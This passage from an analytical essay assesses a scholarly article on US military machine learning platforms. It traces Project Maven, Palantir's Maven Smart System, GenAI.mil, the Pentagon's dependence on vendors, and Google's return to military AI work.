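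Anyone could download TensorFlow, so the Pentagon could have used it without Google's contract. Maven's programmers may have adopted it at some other time, in response to one of these problems, but no available source gives such a date or reason.

A simpler explanation for why the Pentagon went to companies like Google is the amount of video it had to process. Shanahan recalled that when his team complained about this, advisers told it to look at how much video YouTube took in every day. The working group had already decided in 2016 to look for help in Silicon Valley, and the setbacks described in the article came mostly afterwards.

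### Was TensorFlow the template?

The article's weaker claim, that the military learned from Maven that it needed a common platform, still holds. Shanahan said that Maven became the basis for the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and argued that frequent updates required a shared infrastructure, which the center was building as the Joint Common Foundation. Cook called for the same thing after his own frustrations at Maven. All these men had an interest in getting such a platform funded, and they were writing or speaking in 2020, with hindsight. But they were also among the people responsible for military AI, so their reasons are good evidence of why the Pentagon wanted one.

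The stronger claim, that TensorFlow was the model for this platform, has much less support. TensorFlow does not appear in Cook's article, Clarke and Shultz's essay, or Blank's summary of Shanahan's talk. Shanahan described the Joint Common Foundation as a secure environment on top of a cloud service, where anyone in the department could find data, AI tools and programming notebooks. TensorFlow would be one of the tools inside such an environment. Cook wanted to copy how commercial developers work in general. The only machine learning library he named was PyTorch, because his team had been stuck with an old version.

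In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says Cukor wanted Google to make "a kind of Google Earth for war", a digital map of the battlefield on which a user could click on a white dot, take its coordinates and target it. Such a map displays what models have found, so it is a different product from a machine learning platform, which is used to build models. Cukor never got the team he wanted at Google, and once it was clear the company would not renew its contract, he called Palantir.

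## Whose platforms does the US military now depend on?

When Hoijtink and Planqué-van Hardeveld wrote their article, the US military was building its own machine learning platforms. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center had the Joint Common Foundation, the Army had Coeus, and the Air Force had Platform One. Janes reported that officials at the center wanted to "stitch together" these systems into a "fabric of platforms". Hoijtink and Planqué-van Hardeveld treat this plan as evidence of where the whole military was heading. By 2026, however, commanders in every region shared a system that Palantir sold them.

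### The plan for in-house platforms

Brigadier General Matt Easley, who ran the Army's AI task force, told Inside Defense that the Army intended Coeus to let its units train models in the cloud. The "soldier coder" would do some of this work at or near the front. Suppose a detector that works well over farmland keeps mistaking desert rocks for trucks. A soldier coder would label some local footage, retrain the shared model on it and use the corrected version. The footage would also go to the common store, where a unit in another desert could find it. In the article, this is the military version of Helmond's double movement.

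*'Prototype warfare'* (Hoijtink, 2022), a second article from the same year, describes the way of fighting that such a loop would serve. The term comes from Robert Leonhard, a US lieutenant colonel who argued in 1998 that technology would soon change too fast for mass production, and that armies should therefore field small numbers of prototypes made for particular missions. Shanahan used the same term for Project Maven. Hoijtink argues that experimenting has since become an end in itself, with armies taking unfinished technology into operations, collecting data on how it performs, and treating a failure as a reason for the next trial. The retraining that followed Maven's burka problem fits this well. A common platform makes such a cycle much easier, because without one, what a unit learns tends to stay within that unit.

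Hoijtink thinks this makes military projects hard to criticize, because it is hard to say that they have failed and officials fend off legal and ethical objections by calling the projects experiments. Her main case is a Dutch army data centre, set up in March 2020, that used the pandemic to practise gathering online data, including data on protest movements, without a legal basis. When a newspaper exposed it, the defence minister, Ank Bijleveld, told parliament that the centre was "experimental in character". But she also paused its work and ordered an investigation, so the excuse only partly succeeded. Hoijtink is more convincing when she argues that the risk of a new detector's mistakes falls on the people under the drone, who were never asked to take part in the test.

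### What became of the in-house platforms

In 2022 the Pentagon merged the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and several other bodies into the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The history in CDAO's *Organization* does not mention the Joint Common Foundation, but its entries for 2022 and 2023 include the start of "rationalizing enterprise platforms and services", which probably means that the office closed the foundation or folded it into something else. The date and reasons are unclear, as is what happened to Coeus.

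At least part of Platform One has lasted. The Department of the Air Force's *Consolidation of Iron Bank Data Operations Team Requirement* (April 2026) announced a new contract to support Iron Bank, Platform One's store of vetted software packages. But the Air Force uses Platform One to build and secure all kinds of software, so its survival is weak evidence for the spread of machine learning platforms in particular.

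Soldier coders also exist, but the one described in the U.S. Army's *Army Intelligence* works in an office team, not alone near the front as the article pictured. He is a data engineer at the Army's AI Integration Center, the successor to Easley's task force. His team includes two other active-duty service members and at least four contracted software developers, so contractors outnumber soldiers.

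The article does not discuss Advana, the most important in-house system. Advana began as a tool for the Pentagon's accounts and became its main data platform, which staff also used for logistics and for planning large wars. A single contractor held the main contract, and the CDAO planned to open the work to many companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon halted that competition, according to DefenseScoop (2025). So many expert staff had left by then that an official told Defense One (2025), "Literally, there's no one else to do it". The CDAO also abolished its chief technology officer's directorate, which had received more than $340 million in fiscal 2024, as reported in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of ‘efficiencies’*. A CDAO official said this would make little difference because every other directorate had its own technical staff.

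The main Maven Smart System contract dates from May 2024, before these cuts, so the cuts may have deepened the Pentagon's dependence on Palantir but did not start it. The Pentagon also hasn't given up on running a data platform. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that his office was turning Advana into a "War Data Platform" for warfighting and intelligence, while the old version continued to handle finance and audits. He called the War Data Platform and the Maven Smart System his office's two flagships.

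### The Maven Smart System

The fullest public account of Palantir's software is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Gregory Allen, who co-wrote it, had earlier explained the Pentagon's interest in TensorFlow while working at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

The Maven Smart System puts many sources of data on one map. US Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024, including drone video, satellite images and radar. Computer-vision models search the pictures and put a yellow box around each possible target. A user can select a target, compare the aircraft or weapons that could strike it by time, distance and fuel, order the strike, and watch the result. Stanley said in a public demonstration that this had previously taken "eight or nine systems". One of the older systems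 whose tasks Maven now automates is the Command Post Computing Environment, according to the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*. Staff also use Maven for logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

The May 2024 contract for the Maven Smart System was worth up to $480 million over five years and at first covered five combatant commands, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. By March 2026 every combatant command used the system, as Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported. That month Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, ordered officials to make it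 a "program of record", with its own line in the budget, by the end of September. A senior official quoted in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September.

The war with Iran accounts for part of that growth. Stanley said Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. His figures for speed are harder to use, because he told Congress in one written statement that targeting had gone both "from days into seconds" and "from weeks to hours". He may have been describing different stages of the work, but he didn't say which.

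In June 2026 the Marine Corps added a reporting tool, which *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool* (Terrill, 2026) presents as a further extension of Maven. The Corps told its commands to provide user accounts from 1 October to everyone with the right clearance, at every level. NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025. According to Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, that version became fully operational on 22 June 2026, with approval for classified networks.

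### Does the article's definition cover it?

Unlike TensorFlow, the Maven Smart System is proprietary. Palantir owns the code, and the Pentagon pays for access under a contract. The system is close to the map that Cukor had wanted from Google, so most of its users act on the output of existing models. From 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency was responsible for producing Maven's computer-vision models, so users saw little of how they were built.

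An officer who picks a target from a list of detections is "doing" machine learning, which is part of what Hoijtink and Planqué-van Hardeveld's definition covers. But they also say that a machine learning platform gives people what they need to code models as well as deploy them, and Maven offers most users only the means to deploy them. Some users can do more. For example, a tool called Maven Logic lets people without programming skills build functions on top of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, though even they are instructing a finished model rather than training one. Maven therefore fits a generous reading of the definition, but it doesn't fit well with the emphasis on decentralized development in the article's abstract.

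That emphasis better suits GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's site for commercial language models. By May 2026 it had over 1.2 million users, who had deployed more than 60,000 AI agents, or programs that use such a model to carry out tasks. Ordinary staff are building on a scale that the planners of the Joint Common Foundation could hardly have hoped for. This requires very few soldiers who can code, because the companies have already trained the models.

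The double movement has held up better than the definition. Stanley's office installs small computers in field units and links them to Maven. The computers send local data to the shared system and give the units access to it. Retraining, however, may move away from the front. In a planned network of government computing centres called AI Arsenal, Stanley has regional centres adjusting models to local equipment and dialects. The portable units closest to the fighting would run models on fresh drone footage and signals.

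### Can the Pentagon still leave?

In *Platforms on the Frontline*, Hoijtink and van der Kist moved from studying platforms on which people build models to studying the products of companies like Palantir and Anduril, a maker of drones and military software. They predict that the platform model will lead to "new monopolies and dependencies". In their account, Palantir and Anduril let the military, older arms manufacturers and start-ups build applications on their software, which makes it more useful and attracts more users. More users attract more developers and investment, and the leading companies can buy up rivals. As the customer's data and routines become tied to one system, switching to another becomes too expensive (lock-in). The state then has trouble controlling a supplier that it can't replace.

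The part about outsiders is largely right. In March 2026 Palantir showed how detections from another company's AI could go straight into Maven.

It is less clear whether users attract more users. A shared map is more useful when the neighbouring command also uses it, and Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, told DefenseScoop that Maven was growing "because people like it". But Facebook's users each chose to join, whereas Feinberg and the Marine Corps ordered adoption. A single customer makes the large decisions, and it could in principle move all those users to another platform.

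The best evidence of how hard it is to change supplier comes from a dispute over one component of Maven. Its language functions ran on Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "Supply Chain Risk", which forced contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon products, and President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using it within six months. Anthropic went to court. Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, admitted that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that connecting other models to classified networks took a lot of work.

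If replacing one model is this difficult, replacing the system that connects at least 179 data sources must be far harder. Palantir says its software works with many different models. That keeps the Pentagon from depending on any one AI laboratory, but it also means the Pentagon will still rely on Palantir when it switches laboratories.

Officials have a reasonable case for accepting this dependence. Drew Cukor, who ran Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time assembling data and 3 per cent analysing it. Using several competing systems could bring back some of that assembly work. Stanley argues that the Pentagon should "leverage – not compete with" industry, and points out that private companies spent over $400 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. Feinberg expects the new budget status to bring stricter testing and clearer lines of responsibility.

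The contract also gives some protection. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, quotes a Marine Corps message that describes Maven as a government-owned, contractor-operated platform whose data and interfaces belong to the Defense Department. Owning the data is important because the Pentagon could give it to a new supplier. But Stanley has also called Maven "Palantir's software-as-a-service product", and customers don't normally own software they buy as a service. Most likely, the government owns the data and interfaces, while Palantir owns the software that makes them useful. A new supplier would still have to rebuild that software and retrain more than 100,000 people.

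Palantir's Maven has some competition. The Army is testing Next Generation Command and Control, a platform that brings together more than 40 applications, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Anduril leads one of the teams building it, but Palantir is a partner in that team, so the Army's alternative to Maven also depends partly on Palantir.

The last step in Hoijtink and van der Kist's argument, the loss of state control, needs qualifying. A government that can order its contractors to remove a supplier's product within months has not lost control in any ordinary sense. But it may be unable to carry on without some supplier, especially after cutting its own technical staff. Public oversight is weaker than the government's control. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that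 in November 2026 the Pentagon would not confirm who was in charge of the Maven Smart System.

The economists Andrea Coveri, Claudio Cozza and Dario Guarascio describe the relationship between the US state and Big Tech as mutual dependence, which fits this evidence better than a simple loss of control. Stanley describes the exchange in similar terms, though he approves of it. Industry brings money, talent and new technology, and the military brings operational data and the chance to test systems in live conditions, which no company can get by itself. Hoijtink would probably recognize this live testing as prototype warfare.

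### Google's return

Google refused to renew its Maven contract in 2018 but soon returned to working with the military. Hoijtink and Planqué-van Hardeveld argue that it first came back indirectly, through start-ups that attract less public attention. Their example is Labelbox, which sells a platform for labelling training data. A venture fund owned by Google invested $10 million in the company in 2019, and the US Air Force became a customer in May 2020.

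This is weak evidence of a strategy. The investment came a year before the Air Force contract, and many civilian companies need labelled data, so the fund had an ordinary commercial reason to invest. The Intercept's report that Google gave training data and engineering help to start-ups, including some that worked for the military, is stronger evidence, but it doesn't establish that Google did so to avoid scrutiny.

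Google soon stopped needing intermediaries and won the Defense Innovation Unit contract under its own name. In February 2025 it deleted from its AI principles the promise, made after the Maven protest, not to build AI for weapons. Google's Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil when the Pentagon opened it that December. In 2026 Google, OpenAI and SpaceX each agreed to supply their technology for classified networks. When CSIS published its account, it was unclear whether any of these companies' models would run inside Maven. If Palantir chooses Gemini, Google will return to Maven, which it left because its employees protested.

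The article was right that ties between Google and the military would deepen, and right not to treat Google's 2018 withdrawal as a lasting break. It was less accurate about how this would happen, because Google has returned by charging for finished models that it runs itself, and TensorFlow has had little to do with it. The Pentagon needs a continuing agreement with Google to use Gemini, whereas it could keep its copy of TensorFlow whatever Google decided.
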